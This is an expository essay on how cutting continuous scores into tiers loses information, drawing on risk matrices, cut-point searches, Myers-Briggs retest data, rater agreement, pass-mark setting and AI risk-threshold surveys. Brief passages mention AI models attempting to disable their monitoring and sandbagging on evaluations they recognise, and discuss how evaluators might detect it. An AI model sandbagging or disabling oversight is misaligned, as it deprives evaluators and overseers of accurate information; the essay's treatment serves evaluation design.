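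Extra tiers preserve more information, but they also add lines for a score to fall near. Suppose the standard error is a fifth of the standard deviation of the scores. With one line at the median, about 16 percent of systems score within one standard error of it. The best division into four tiers has three lines, and about 36 percent of systems score that close to one of them. A mistake between neighbouring tiers may be less serious than a mistake between "safe" and "dangerous", but only if the rules on either side of each line are similar. If crossing one line triggers a ban and crossing the others triggers paperwork, almost all the harm will come from errors at the ban line.

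### Risk matrices

Many organisations rate risk on two scales at once. A risk matrix is a grid with bands of likelihood along one side and bands of severity along the other, and each cell has a priority level, often a colour from green to red. In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Louis Anthony Cox (2008) analysed how well such grids reproduce the ranking given by multiplying each risk's likelihood by its severity. He estimated that a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously rank fewer than a tenth of randomly chosen pairs of hazards.

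A single cell of a risk matrix can hold very different risks. Suppose likelihood and severity each run from 0 to 1 in three equal bands, and risk is their product. A hazard with 0.34 on both scales has a risk of about 0.12, and one with 0.66 on both has a risk of about 0.44. Both fall in the middle cell, although the second risk is almost four times as large. In the lowest cell, a hazard with 0.30 on both scales has 900 times the risk of one with 0.01 on both. Krisper (2021), in *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales*, calls this "range compression" and lists it among 24 problems with risk matrices.

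A matrix can also reverse a ranking. On the same grid, a hazard with a likelihood of 0.32 and a severity of 0.65 has a risk of 0.21, and a hazard with 0.35 on both has a risk of 0.12. But an ordinary matrix gives the second hazard higher priority, because it is medium on both scales, while the first is low on likelihood and medium on severity. Few people would defend that order, since the first hazard is almost as likely as the second and nearly twice as severe.

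A risk matrix performs worst when severe hazards tend to be unlikely and mild ones common. Suppose a matrix splits likelihood and severity at 0.5, and the two values add up to 0.75 for every hazard. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.10 and a severity of 0.65 is rated medium because it is high on one scale, but its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.065. A hazard with a likelihood of 0.37 and a severity of 0.38 is rated low because it is low on both scales, yet its risk is 0.14. Every medium-rated hazard in this set has a smaller risk than every low-rated one. Louis Cox called a matrix in such conditions "worse than useless" because random choices would lead to better decisions on average.

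Cox's criticism depends partly on multiplying likelihood by severity. A government that gives catastrophes more weight than their expected loss might deliberately rank a rare disaster above a frequent nuisance. It could defend the last example that way, but not the pair with nearly equal likelihoods. The criticism also depends on which hazards are being ranked. Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* (2009) explains that part of the analysis assumes likelihood and severity are independent and spread evenly over their scales. A real set of hazards could be easier or harder to rank.

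Louis Cox also set a modest standard that a matrix can meet, called weak consistency, which requires every risk in the top (red) category to be larger than every risk in the bottom (green) one. This rules out any grid in which a red cell shares an edge with a green one, because two hazards on either side of that edge can have almost identical risks. A designer therefore needs a middle category between them, and even then the guarantee covers only comparisons between red and green.

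Krisper would replace risk matrices with fully quantitative methods. The more recent *Warnings based on risk matrices* (2025) keeps the matrix but bases it on probability forecasts of a hazard's severity or impact. It uses these forecasts to produce multi-level public warnings and provides a method for evaluating the warnings afterwards. This removes some of the inconsistency, but it requires forecasts with meaningful probabilities. Weather services can check such forecasts against long records, while an AI evaluator estimating the chance of an unprecedented attack has little to check against.

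### Cut-points chosen from the data

Trying many cut-points and keeping the one that best separates good outcomes from bad makes a false positive more likely, even though it looks more objective than choosing a round number. If a score has no relationship with the outcome, a test at one preselected cut-point will give a false positive 5 percent of the time. Ten independent tests would give at least one false positive 40 percent of the time. Tests at neighbouring cut-points are not independent because they share most of their data, but Royston and colleagues still put the false-positive rate for this kind of search at around 25 to 50 percent.

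Their liver-disease trial also shows how unstable a cut-point can be. They looked for the age that best separated patients who died sooner from those who lived longer. When they considered age alone, the best cut-point was 45 years. After adjustment for other factors it was 65, although 52 fitted almost equally well. They then split the patients at random into two halves, found the best cut-point in each half, and repeated this 50 times. In 41 of the 50 runs, the cut-point was about 52 in one half and about 65 in the other, so a 60-year-old would count as old in one and young in the other. The two halves agreed exactly in only one run.

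Searching for the best cut-point also exaggerates the size of an effect. At the best cut-point in the full sample, older patients had 4.2 times the death rate of younger ones. When Royston and colleagues split the sample in half and classified the patients in each half using the cut-point found in the other, the median ratio over 50 runs was 1.8.

Research groups that search their own data for the best cut-point will tend to choose different ones. Royston and colleagues report 19 different cut-points in breast cancer studies for the share of tumour cells that are copying their DNA. The same could happen with AI if institutes each chose the benchmark score that best predicted incidents in their own records. The AI cut-points would probably be even less stable, because incidents are rare and models change quickly.

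Cutting a scale can raise a correlation by chance, so a higher correlation after a cut does not prove that the cut was right, although researchers sometimes treat it as proof. In simulations by MacCallum and colleagues, a median split raised the correlation 41 percent of the time when the true correlation was 0.10 and the samples had 50 cases. This happened only about 4 percent of the time when the true correlation was 0.30 and the samples had 300 cases.

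### When cutting does little harm

Despite these warnings, cutting scales is common. MacCallum and colleagues found it in 110 of 958 articles in three leading psychology journals, and only 22 of the 110 gave a reason. For *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization*, DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci (2009) asked 66 researchers who had published work with split scales and 53 who had published in a methods journal to justify the practice. They then tested many of the suggested justifications with simulations. Continuous scores did better in most circumstances. Split scores did as well or better in some specific situations, but never substantially better.

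MacCallum and colleagues accept cutting a scale in two rare cases. The first is when a natural type underlies the scale, as long as a taxometric study supports the type and shows where the line belongs. The second is when the scale is a count with many cases at one end. Many people smoke no cigarettes, so "smoker" and "non-smoker" is a meaningful division, although it hides the difference between smoking two a day and forty. Counts of models' attempts to disable their monitoring could look similar, with zero for most models and a range of values for the rest.

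A label can also predict harm better than a score when harm jumps suddenly. Suppose damage is zero below some level of skill and constant above it. A label with its cutoff at exactly that level predicts the damage perfectly. If the jump is at the median, the skill score used in a straight-line prediction has a correlation of only 0.80 with the damage, the same factor as in the attenuation formula. But the label loses its advantage if the cutoff is in the wrong place, and an analyst who kept the scores could fit a curve with a jump in it. Cohen regarded such patterns as uncommon in the social sciences. They may be more common in computer security, where an attack can fail completely until the last step works.

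*The median split* (2015) reopened the argument in consumer research. It maintains that median splits are "perfectly acceptable" when the predictors are uncorrelated. That condition removes the false effects that arise from cutting correlated scores, but each cut still loses information. *Median splits, Type II errors, and false–positive consumer psychology* (2015) disputes the conceptual case for median splits and reports technical errors in the simulations behind it. AI evaluations would seldom meet the condition of uncorrelated predictors, because scores for different abilities tend to rise together.

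Royston and colleagues object to cutting measurements into groups during analysis but accept that doctors need groups to decide on treatment. They advise keeping every measurement continuous, combining them into one risk score and dividing only that final score. In the liver-disease data, the model with continuous measurements explained 31 percent more of the variation in survival than the one that split age and bilirubin at their medians. They then divided the continuous model's risk score into four groups, whose chances of surviving three years ranged from about 25 to 90 percent.

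## Retest studies of whether labels stay the same

If a label describes something lasting, a person or AI system that gets it today should usually get it again next month. Psychologists check this by giving people the same test twice. Their best-known example is the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator, a questionnaire that sorts people into 16 personality types. Critics often say that about half of people change type within weeks, which is roughly right for some versions of the test, although the scores behind the types are fairly stable. Much of the instability comes from cutting the scores into letters, because a small change in a score near a cutoff can change the letter. A small change can move an AI system into a different tier in the same way.

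### Retesting the Myers-Briggs types

Katharine Briggs and her daughter Isabel Briggs Myers based the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator on Carl Jung's theory of psychological types. It has four scales: extraversion–introversion, sensing–intuition, thinking–feeling and judging–perceiving. Each scale is cut at its midpoint to turn the score into a letter, and the four letters together give a type such as ISTJ. In the theory, the letters stand for natural types. The Myers-Briggs Company, which publishes the test, describes thinking and feeling as "qualitatively different" ways of making decisions. McCrae and Costa tested the idea of distinct types on 468 adults in *Reinterpreting the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator from the perspective of the five-factor model* (1989). They found no support for it and concluded that the test measures four relatively independent dimensions.

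The claim that half of people change type comes largely from the psychologist Pittenger. *A Critique of The Myers Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)* quotes two versions of it. In 1993 he wrote that "as many as 50 percent" changed type in several studies, even over intervals as short as five weeks. The 2005 version drops "as many as" and gives the figure as 50 percent over five weeks. One sample in the test's 1985 manual matches this description. It included 177 people retested after five weeks, and 52 percent of them changed at least one letter. Daugherty (1995), in *Psychological Types and Temperaments*, reprinted the manual's figures for four samples. The last column below is the product of the agreement rates for the four letters.

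| Time between tests | People | Kept a given letter | Kept all four letters | Product of the four rates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 weeks | 177 | 81–89% | 48% | 50% |
| 14–17 months | 126 | 75–87% | 37% | 38% |
| 2 years | 329 | 71–77% | 31% | 30% |
| 4.5 years | 120 | 66–72% | 24% | 21% |

The last two columns are close, so the four letters seem to change almost independently. A person's type changes if any one letter changes, so a modest risk on each letter adds up to a large risk for the whole type.

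Labels stay the same somewhat more often with newer versions of the test. The Myers-Briggs Company reports that just over half of people in its international sample kept all four letters, and that 90 percent kept at least three. Salem Press reports that 65 percent of people who took an earlier version, Form M, had the same four letters after four weeks. There is less evidence of this kind than the test's popularity might suggest. Erford, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A 25-Year Review and Psychometric Synthesis of the Myers–Briggs Type Indicator (MBTI)*, analysed results from 193 studies that used Form M and noted that most research with the test does not examine its quality as a measurement.

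### Why reliable scores give unstable types

A formula links the stability of a score to the stability of its label. Suppose many people take a test twice, their scores follow a normal distribution each time, and the two sets of scores have a correlation of ρ. If a cut at the median turns each score into one of two letters, the chance that a person gets the same letter twice is

1/2 + arcsin(ρ)/π

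with the arcsine in radians. A little geometry shows why:

1. Put both scores on a scale with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, so that the cut is at 0. The second score then equals ρ times the first, plus an independent random part.
2. Plot each person as a point, with the first score on one axis and the random part, rescaled to a standard deviation of 1, on the other. The points form a round cloud, in which every direction from the centre is equally common.
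3. One straight line through the centre separates high from low first scores, and another separates high from low second scores. The angle between the lines is arccos(ρ).
4. People whose letter changes lie in the two wedges between the lines. The wedges cover 2 × arccos(ρ) out of the full circle of 2π, so the share who change is arccos(ρ)/π. Subtracting this from 1 gives the formula.

With a correlation of 0.8, the lines are about 37 degrees apart. The two wedges between them cover 74 of the 360 degrees, so 20 percent of people change letter and 80 percent keep it. If a type consists of four independent letters, the chance of keeping all four is 0.80 to the fourth power, or 0.40. With a correlation of 0.9, the chance is 0.86 for one letter and 0.54 for all four. For 90 percent of people to keep their type, each scale would need a retest correlation of about 0.997, which is higher than a questionnaire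 can achieve.

The formula fits some of the Myers-Briggs data very well. *MBTI Form M Manual Supplement* (Schaubhut, Herk and Thompson, 2009) gives four-week correlations of 0.94 to 0.97 from the Form M manual. These imply that 66 percent of people would keep their type, and the reported figure is 65 percent. The formula underestimates stability for the international version, where correlations of 0.81 to 0.86 over periods of up to 15 weeks imply 43 percent, but the company found that just over half kept their type. The real scores may not follow a bell curve with the cut at the median. The scales are also not completely independent, since judging–perceiving overlaps somewhat with two of the others, which would make people more likely to keep all four letters.

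When the Myers-Briggs test came out, its letters were already less reliable than the scores behind them. Ross and Stricker (1962), in *The Intercorrelations and Reliability of the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator Scales*, estimated reliability from how consistently people answered within a single sitting. It was mostly in the 0.70s and low 0.80s for the scores and in the 0.40s and 0.50s for the letters. This is close to the theoretical prediction that when two scores correlate at 0.75, the letters from splitting them at the median correlate at only 0.54.

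Retest correlations also depend on who takes the test again. Schaubhut and colleagues followed 409 people in the publisher's commercial database who had completed Form M twice, at intervals from less than a week to more than four years. The correlations were 0.67 to 0.73, which implies that only about 31 percent would keep their type. Among the 70 people who retook it within three weeks, the correlations were 0.65 to 0.81, still well below the manual's four-week figures. People who choose to repeat a commercial test may be unusual, perhaps because they doubted their first result. But the difference from the manual's figures is large enough that any figure for the test's stability should be reported with its sample and interval.

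### What supporters of types reply

The Myers-Briggs Company argues that it is a good result for half of people to get the same type on a retest, because random assignment to 16 types would give the same type twice only 6.25 percent of the time. This shows that the test is not pure noise, but beating chance is a low standard for a label people may use to choose a career.

A better reply is that nobody judges other personality tests this way. The NEO questionnaires, which many academic psychologists prefer, report a score for each of five traits. Schaubhut and colleagues list three-month retest correlations of 0.75 to 0.83 for these scores. If someone split each score at its median into high and low, and the traits were independent, only about 31 percent of people would get the same five labels twice. The Myers-Briggs is therefore not unusually erratic, but its theory requires the letters,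 whereas NEO users can keep the scores.

The company also points out that when people change one letter, it is usually the one on which their preference was least clear. The formula's assumptions imply the same. With a retest correlation of 0.8, a person who first scores a tenth of a standard deviation from the cut has a 55 percent chance of keeping the letter, compared with more than 99 percent for someone two standard deviations away. This defends the scores better than the letters, because a letter alone doesn't show how close a person is to the cut.

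The publisher treats the questionnaire's result as a starting point. A trained practitioner discusses it with the person, who then decides on a "best-fit" type. That label could well be steadier, though partly because people might remember what they decided.

### Diagnoses and other rare labels

Psychiatric diagnosis also turns degrees into categories. A diagnosis of borderline personality disorder, for example, requires at least five of nine symptoms, so a patient who goes from five symptoms to four no longer qualifies. *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011) compared the two kinds of measure in meta-analyses of 58 studies with 59,575 participants. Continuous measures were 15 percent more reliable and 37 percent more valid, so a reliability of 0.70 for a category would become about 0.80 for a score. The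 advantage appeared across types of samples and forms of mental disorder, with little evidence of exceptions.

The gain in validity is close to what the attenuation formula predicts for a single cutoff with about a quarter of people above it. With this gain, researchers can also detect a weak relationship using just over half as many patients.

Most diagnoses apply to a small minority, so the cut lies far from the median. The simple arcsine formula no longer holds there, but the same normal model gives these results:

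| Share above the cut | Correlation between tests | Same label both times | Share of those first above the cut who are above it again |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| 50% | 0.9 | 86% | 86% |
| 10% | 0.8 | 91% | 56% |
| 10% | 0.9 | 94% | 69% |
| 1% | 0.8 | 99% | 38% |
| 1% | 0.9 | 99% | 54% |

As a label becomes rarer, overall agreement rises because almost everyone is below the cutoff both times, but those who get the label are less likely to keep it. If a tenth of people qualify for a diagnosis and scores on the two tests correlate at 0.8, 44 percent of those who qualify the first time will not qualify the second time, and an equal number of new people will take their place. A clinic that followed only its original patients might take this for recovery. Yet those patients' average score on the second test would still be 1.4 standard deviations above the general average, higher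 than the cutoff of 1.28. A study that reports "99 percent agreement" on a rare label should therefore also report how many of the labelled cases kept it.

### Separating chance error from real change

A changed label may reflect a real change in the person rather than measurement error. The length of the interval can help separate the two, because measurement error alone should change as many labels after five weeks as after five years, while real change accumulates. In the 1985 Myers-Briggs figures, people kept an average of 84 percent of their letters after five weeks and 68 percent after four and a half years. By the arcsine formula, these percentages correspond to correlations of about 0.88 and 0.54. If the five-week loss is all measurement error, dividing 0.54 by 0.88 gives a correlation of about 0.61 between people's true scores four and a half years apart. This estimate is rough because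 the two samples included different people, but it suggests that both error and real change contributed to the changed labels.

People can change even in the short time between two tests. *Diurnal Changes on the Myers-Briggs Type Indicator* tested 11 people in the morning, afternoon and evening of two consecutive workdays. Their scores shifted with the time of day, especially on extraversion and sensing, and interviews suggested that the shifts were genuine. The sample is far too small to settle the matter, but the possibility of real change complicates any retest. If a person really is more outgoing in the evening, a questionnaire that detects this is working properly, and the mistake is giving that person one permanent label.

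### Retesting AI systems

Evaluators can retest an AI model far more easily than a person, because an unchanged model carries over no memory or fatigue from the first test. Its score can still change. A language model usually generates its words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce a right answer on one run and a wrong one on the next. Scores may also depend on the choice of tasks, the wording of the instructions and the tools the model can use.

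An invented example shows how many labels each of these could change. Suppose a large group of models has true success rates on hacking tasks that average 50 percent, with a standard deviation of 10 points. A tier begins at 50 percent. Each test has 100 tasks, so the standard error is about 5 points. Reliability is the variance of the true rates divided by the total variance, 100 / (100 + 25) = 0.80. Suppose also that a typical model always solves 40 of the tasks in a given test, never solves another 40, and has an even chance on each of the remaining 20.

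| What differs at the second test | Models whose label changes |
|---|---|
| Nothing; the same 100 tasks run again | 9% |
| 100 new tasks of the same kind | 20% |
| 100 new tasks, and a wording that moves each model's score by its own amount (typically 5 points) | 24% |
| Better tools that add 5 points to every model's true rate, with no chance error | 19%, all upwards |

Rerunning the same tasks understates the error because only the 20 uncertain tasks can come out differently, so the typical chance error between runs is about 2 points instead of 5. A company that repeats its own test and gets nearly the same score has shown that the model behaves consistently on those tasks. It knows less about how the model would do on other tasks of the same kind, which a capability label is supposed to describe.

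Adding tasks reduces chance error but does little to reduce error from wording. With 400 new tasks and the same wording, the share of labels that change falls from 20 to 11 percent. If the wording changes as well, the share falls only from 24 to 18 percent, because every task in a test shares the same instructions. To reduce this error, evaluators would need to try several wordings and average the results. Similarly, repeating a personality questionnaire for language models in a fixed form, even 15 times as in the study of four models described earlier, cannot show whether a model's profile would stay the same with different wording.

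Better tools can also change labels. If a program for running code raises every model's success rate by 5 points, 19 percent of the labels change, even though the ranking stays the same and the two tests correlate perfectly. A retest correlation therefore misses the shift, but the direction of the changes reveals it, because better tools mostly move models up, while chance error moves about as many up as down across a line at the median. The change is real if the label classifies the combination of model and tools, which has become more dangerous, but not if it classifies the model alone, which is the same as before.

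When a developer updates a model, the old result may no longer apply, even if the product keeps its name. To find out whether the update mattered, evaluators should run the old and new versions several times each on the same tasks, with the same wording and tools. Without repeated runs, they may mistake ordinary variation for progress.

A set of labels for several hazards is less stable than a single label, as with the four Myers-Briggs letters. If models were retested on 100 new tasks in each of four areas and split at the median in each, only 40 percent would keep all four labels. With 400 tasks per area, 63 percent would. The true figures would probably be somewhat higher, because models close to the line in one area may be close to it in others. A top tier that holds only a tenth of models is also unstable, like a rare diagnosis. If scores on the two tests had a correlation of 0.8, 44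 percent of the tier's members would score below the line on the second test, even if the models had not changed.

Repeated testing makes selective reporting possible. A model whose true score is one standard error above a cutoff will score below it in about 16 percent of tests. If a company runs five independent tests, it has a 58 percent chance of getting at least one result below the cutoff, which it could then publish. The average of all five would be below the cutoff only about 1 percent of the time. Retesting makes a label more trustworthy only if the evaluator decides in advance how to combine the results.

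Retesting cannot detect a model that sandbags in every test. If the model recognises only some of the tests, its scores may fall into two clusters, which would give evaluators a reason to investigate. Otherwise, evaluators have to compare its behaviour in tests with its behaviour in ordinary use, or make the tests too realistic for the model to distinguish from ordinary use.

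## Expert surveys and rater tests of tiers and cut-points

If a decision depends on a scale with no natural break, someone has to choose a cut-point. Examiners have set pass marks for decades, and they have formal methods for turning expert judgement into a number. AI experts agree that risk thresholds need a justification, but they don't agree on what would count as one. People who apply a cut-point may still disagree about which side of it a system falls on.

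### How examiners set a pass mark

A nursing exam should pass the candidates who can work safely, but nursing knowledge comes in degrees. In 1971 William Angoff, a psychologist at the American testing organisation ETS, described a way to set the pass mark, and licensing bodies still use versions of it:

1. A panel of experienced nurses agrees on a description of a borderline candidate, who knows just enough to pass.
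2. For each question, each judge estimates the chance that this candidate would answer correctly.
3. Each judge's estimates add up to the score that the judge expects from the borderline candidate.
4. The average of the judges' totals becomes the pass mark.

Here is an invented example with three judges and five questions.

| Question | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.8 |
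| 2 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 3 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |
| 5 | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Total | 3.1 | 3.3 | 2.6 |

The average total is 3.0, so the pass mark is three out of five. Many panels then discuss their estimates, look at how real candidates did, and vote again.

The pass mark has its own standard error, because a different panel would have chosen different numbers. In this example it is about 0.2 marks, or 4 percent of the total. An error of that size can greatly change how many candidates fail. Suppose a longer exam has a pass mark of 60 percent, and candidates' scores average 65 percent with a standard deviation of 12 points. About 34 percent of candidates fail. Lowering the pass mark to 56 percent would reduce that to 23 percent, and raising it to 64 percent would increase it to 47 percent.

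AI evaluators could use the same method for a hacking test. The judges would imagine a model that is only just capable of a serious attack and estimate its chance of completing each task. But they would have less experience to draw on than a teacher who has taught hundreds of borderline students, because nobody has seen many borderline models. Models also tend to fail on different tasks from people, so a task that looks hard to a judge may be easy for a model.

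### The charge of arbitrariness

In *Standards and Criteria* (1978), the education researcher Gene Glass argued that every known way of setting a pass mark was either openly arbitrary or rested on arbitrary premises. The weak premise in Angoff's method is that judges can identify a borderline candidate. People can recognise someone who has no skill and someone who excels, but Glass denied that they can therefore find the exact level below which a person will fail in work or life. He preferred to ask whether performance was getting better or worse, which requires no pass mark.

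A study from two years earlier supports part of his case. Andrew and Hecht had judges set standards for the same exam with two different methods. Separate groups of judges chose similar standards when they used the same method, but the two methods gave significantly different results. A panel's average can therefore be reliable and still depend on the choice of method.

James Popham replied in the same journal that "arbitrary" can mean either capricious or dependent on judgement. A standard can depend on judgement without being capricious. For example, a town that sets a speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour could have defended 45 or 55, but not 150. The town can give reasons for its choice, such as stopping distances and deaths at different speeds, although these reasons don't single out one number.

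Popham's distinction answers the claim that all cut-points are equally bad, but the practical problem remains because many cases may fall within the range of defensible cut-points. Glass's alternative of tracking improvement works for a school system, but a licensing board has to accept or reject each nurse, and an AI company has to release a model or hold it back. A board can at least publish its reasons, have a second panel repeat the exercise and check how many decisions would change if the cut-point moved.

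### Where AI experts agree about thresholds

Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) surveyed experts on how to set such thresholds for AI. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative published the results as *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*. In autumn 2024, the researchers invited 268 people from an OECD network of AI policy experts and 111 other AI researchers. Of these 379 people, 166 took part. Among those who named their sector, academia, government, business and civil society each made up between a fifth and just over a quarter. Participants rated 98 statements from −2 (strongly disagree) to 2 (strongly agree), and about 115 participants were still answering by the last questions.

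| Statement | Average rating |
|---|---|
| Outsiders should be able to verify thresholds | 1.56 |
| Thresholds should be justified | 1.42 |
| Training compute alone should not determine whether a system's risk is unacceptable | 1.20 |
| Compute thresholds should identify systems that need a closer look | 0.68 |
| There should be more than two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.50 |
| There should be two tiers of risk thresholds | 0.02 |
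| There should be a single threshold for unacceptable risk | −0.67 |
| AI companies alone should set thresholds | −1.43 |

The experts widely agreed that compute should not be the only criterion, mainly because it is an imperfect proxy for risk. They disagreed about whether it should have any role, and their answers varied more on the statement that some thresholds should use training compute than on any other. Private-sector experts leaned slightly against using compute to select systems for scrutiny (−0.17), while the other experts favoured it (0.79).

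The experts strongly supported justifying thresholds, but their support for each particular justification was weaker. For risk thresholds, which limit the likelihood and size of harm, expert opinion scored 0.63, limits from other industries 0.61 and cost-benefit analysis 0.59. The risks that people accept in everyday life, such as driving, scored −0.02. For capability thresholds, threat models were a clearer favourite, at 1.05. A threat model describes how an ability could lead to harm, which can show why the ability matters but may not show how much of it is too much.

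The answers on the number of tiers are hard to reconcile. The experts supported a line above which risk is unacceptable (1.25) and a lower line below which it needs no further reduction (0.91). They also agreed that developers should reduce risks between the two lines unless the cost would be grossly disproportionate (0.90). These answers imply three bands separated by two lines, yet the statement that there should be two tiers scored almost exactly zero. Some experts probably wanted more than two, and many were unsure, since about a quarter chose the neutral answer on each of the statements about two or more tiers. The wording evidently affected the answers, so the survey is weak evidence for any particular number of tiers. Support for separate thresholds for different kinds of harm was much firmer (1.22), which favours a profile with a rating for each kind of harm over one overall label.

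The experts also strongly agreed that a company should examine a system further if it exceeds a risk threshold (1.49), but were neutral on a strict rule against deploying it (0.00), mainly because current risk estimates are unreliable. This makes the exact threshold less important, because a system just above it gets further examination rather than an automatic ban.

These experts rated general principles rather than placing a line on a scale, as Angoff's judges did. Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that the survey never directly asked whether thresholds are a suitable tool, and that its questions may have implied that they are. The Oxford initiative has separately proposed standard risk tiers for the industry.

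### Measuring agreement between raters

A tier is useful only if different people would put the same system in it. The percentage of systems on which two raters agree overstates their consistency when a label is rare, as with retests. Suppose two assessors classify 100 systems and each calls ten of them high-risk. If they agree on five high-risk systems and 85 others, their overall agreement is 90 percent, even though they agree on only half of the systems each called high-risk.

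In 1960 Jacob Cohen, the psychologist who later calculated the cost of splitting scales, published a correction for agreement by chance, called kappa:

kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

If both assessors picked their ten high-risk systems at random, they would agree 82 percent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1). Kappa is therefore (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44, where 0 means agreement no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

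### An experiment with four frameworks

Most proposals for classifying AI come without any test of this kind. An early exception is *Classifying AI Systems* (Aiken, 2021), a study from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology. Aiken recruited 361 people in the United States through an online work platform, and they made 1,831 classifications from short descriptions of AI systems, including a missile defence system, a credit scorer and the Go-playing program AlphaGo Zero.

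Each person used one of four frameworks. Frameworks A, B and C covered only a system's autonomy and impact. Framework A rated autonomy as high, medium, low or none, and Framework B as significant, some or minimal. Framework C instead described what the system does without a human: it acts, makes a decision that a human carries out, or only perceives and flags information. Framework D covered nine characteristics, including the sector, the user and the structure of the data.

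Aiken counted a classification as consistent if at least 65 percent of users chose the same level. Users of Framework C reached this standard for impact on five of the eight systems, but for autonomy on only two. Users of Framework D reached it for 51 percent of all characteristics, and did better on the sector and the user than on technical matters such as data structure. For three of the seven systems, their answers about data structure were no better than random.

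The standard is also lenient. If 65 percent of users choose one of three levels and the rest split evenly between the other two, two users picked at random will agree only 48 percent of the time.

Consistent answers could also be wrong. One system predicted harmful drug interactions, and scientists then evaluated its output. Using Framework D, 76 percent of people rated its autonomy as medium, but the experts had rated it low. Another system scored the quality of face photographs for developers of facial recognition, and 64 percent of people thought it posed a risk to fundamental human rights. They may have been reacting to what they had heard about facial recognition in general. However, the expert ratings are an imperfect standard because the experts partly disagreed with each other.

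The results favour levels that describe something observable over "high", "medium" and "low". A summary table of the levels also helped people who used Framework A. But the evidence for any one framework is limited, because with only eight systems, a change in whether one is rated consistently moves the consistency rate for autonomy by 12.5 percentage points. Raters classified the missile defence system consistently and accurately for both autonomy and impact in all of the first three frameworks, which suggests that extreme cases are easy to rate and that a test should include many borderline ones.

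The users were members of the public with little information, so professionals might do better. Eleven US government staff tried the first three frameworks and matched the expert rating 58 percent of the time, compared with 52 percent for the public. Eleven people are too few to support a conclusion, but the result doesn't suggest that expertise eliminates these mismatches.

### Sorting business systems under the EU AI Act

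With legal categories, an assessor may know everything about a system and still be unsure what the law means. In *AI Act* (2023), appliedAI, a German initiative that promotes AI in industry, classified 106 systems for ordinary business functions under the drafts of the EU law.

| Classification under the drafts | Systems | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited | 1 | 1% |
| High-risk | 19 | 18% |
| Low-risk | 44 | 42% |
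| Unclear | 42 | 40% |

The high-risk share could therefore be anywhere from 18 to 58 percent, while the European Commission had expected 5 to 15 percent. Seven of ten systems for accounting and finance could not be clearly classified, but nine of ten for human resources were clearly high-risk and 13 of 14 for marketing and sales were clearly low-risk.

Most of the doubt came from a few legal terms, such as "safety component". Software that predicts when a machine will need repair often isn't part of the machine, so appliedAI could not tell whether it counted as a component. Only a legislator, regulator or court can settle such a case. More testing would not help, because there is no score whose standard error it could reduce.

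The 40 percent figure measures how often appliedAI, which has an interest in lighter rules, could not decide how to classify a system, not how often raters disagreed. The sample was not chosen to represent the market. In appliedAI's discussions with the European institutions, most of the unclear cases seemed likely to end up as low-risk. The study invited members of those institutions to classify the cases themselves and see whether they agreed with one another.

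The final Act changed the legal test for high-risk systems, but some of the same terms are still unclear. The law firm Gowling WLG reports that the Commission has published draft guidelines on the classification. DIHK, the association of German chambers of commerce, responded by asking for clearer definitions of several concepts, including "safety components".

Schnitzer, Hoeving and Zillner (2026), in *Self-Service or Not?*, studied how staff at a company with more than 100,000 employees applied the final text of the EU AI Act. They built a web tool that leads the user through a series of questions to a risk category. Researchers watched 11 employees use it on AI projects from their own work, and another 67 then used it alone. Employees had difficulty with the legal definitions and the scope of the law, and clear explanations and worked examples helped. Each person in the observed sessions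 classified a different project, so these sessions could not show whether two people would agree about the same one. The tool also had to let a system be both high-risk and limited-risk, as the law does, so the EU's categories are not strictly separate tiers.

Some researchers now use language models for this classification. The appliedAI Institute used them to classify the highest-risk product of each of 628 German AI start-ups, which it describes as the largest effort of its kind since the Act entered into force. A model can apply the same instructions to hundreds of companies at little cost. But one model's consistent answers can't replace agreement among independent assessors, because the model may misread an unclear term the same way every time. A better test would have several lawyers, engineers and models classify the same borderline cases, and report how often they agreed on each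 category.

### Letter grades for AI companies

Seven reviewers graded nine AI developers for the *AI Safety Index* (2026) from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that aims to reduce large-scale risks from technology. The grades carry no legal duties, so they are not tiers in the sense used for laws and company policies, but they also divide a scale into labeled levels.

The institute's staff collected evidence on 37 indicators in six domains: risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing. Each reviewer gave every company a letter grade in the domains that matched the reviewer's expertise, and could weight the indicators freely. The institute converted the grades to numbers, with 4.0 for an A, 3.7 for an A−, 3.3 for a B+ and so on down to 0 for an F. It averaged the reviewers' numbers in each domain, then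 averaged the six domains and converted the result back to a letter grade.

The letters in the results table are consistent with always rounding down. The last column below shows the letters the institute would give if it rounded to the nearest grade instead.

| Company | Score | Letter in the results table | Nearest letter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B− |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ |
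| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | D+ |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D− | D |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D− | D |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D− |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | D− |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F |

Six of the nine grades would change. The index's headline findings include three failing companies and no grade above C+, but under the other rule only Mistral would fail and Anthropic would get a B−. Both rules are defensible. The Future of Life Institute is not entirely consistent, since it gives OpenAI a C+ in the text for the same 2.28, and its web page describes a scale without pluses or minuses.

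The letter grades misrepresent some of the differences between companies' scores. xAI and Mistral both have an F although their scores are 0.32 points apart, while xAI and Alibaba Cloud have different grades with scores only 0.22 points apart. An overall grade also hides differences between a company's grades in separate areas. Anthropic has a B+ for information sharing and a D+ for existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. Averaging lets the higher grade offset the lower one, even though being open about a danger does not control it.

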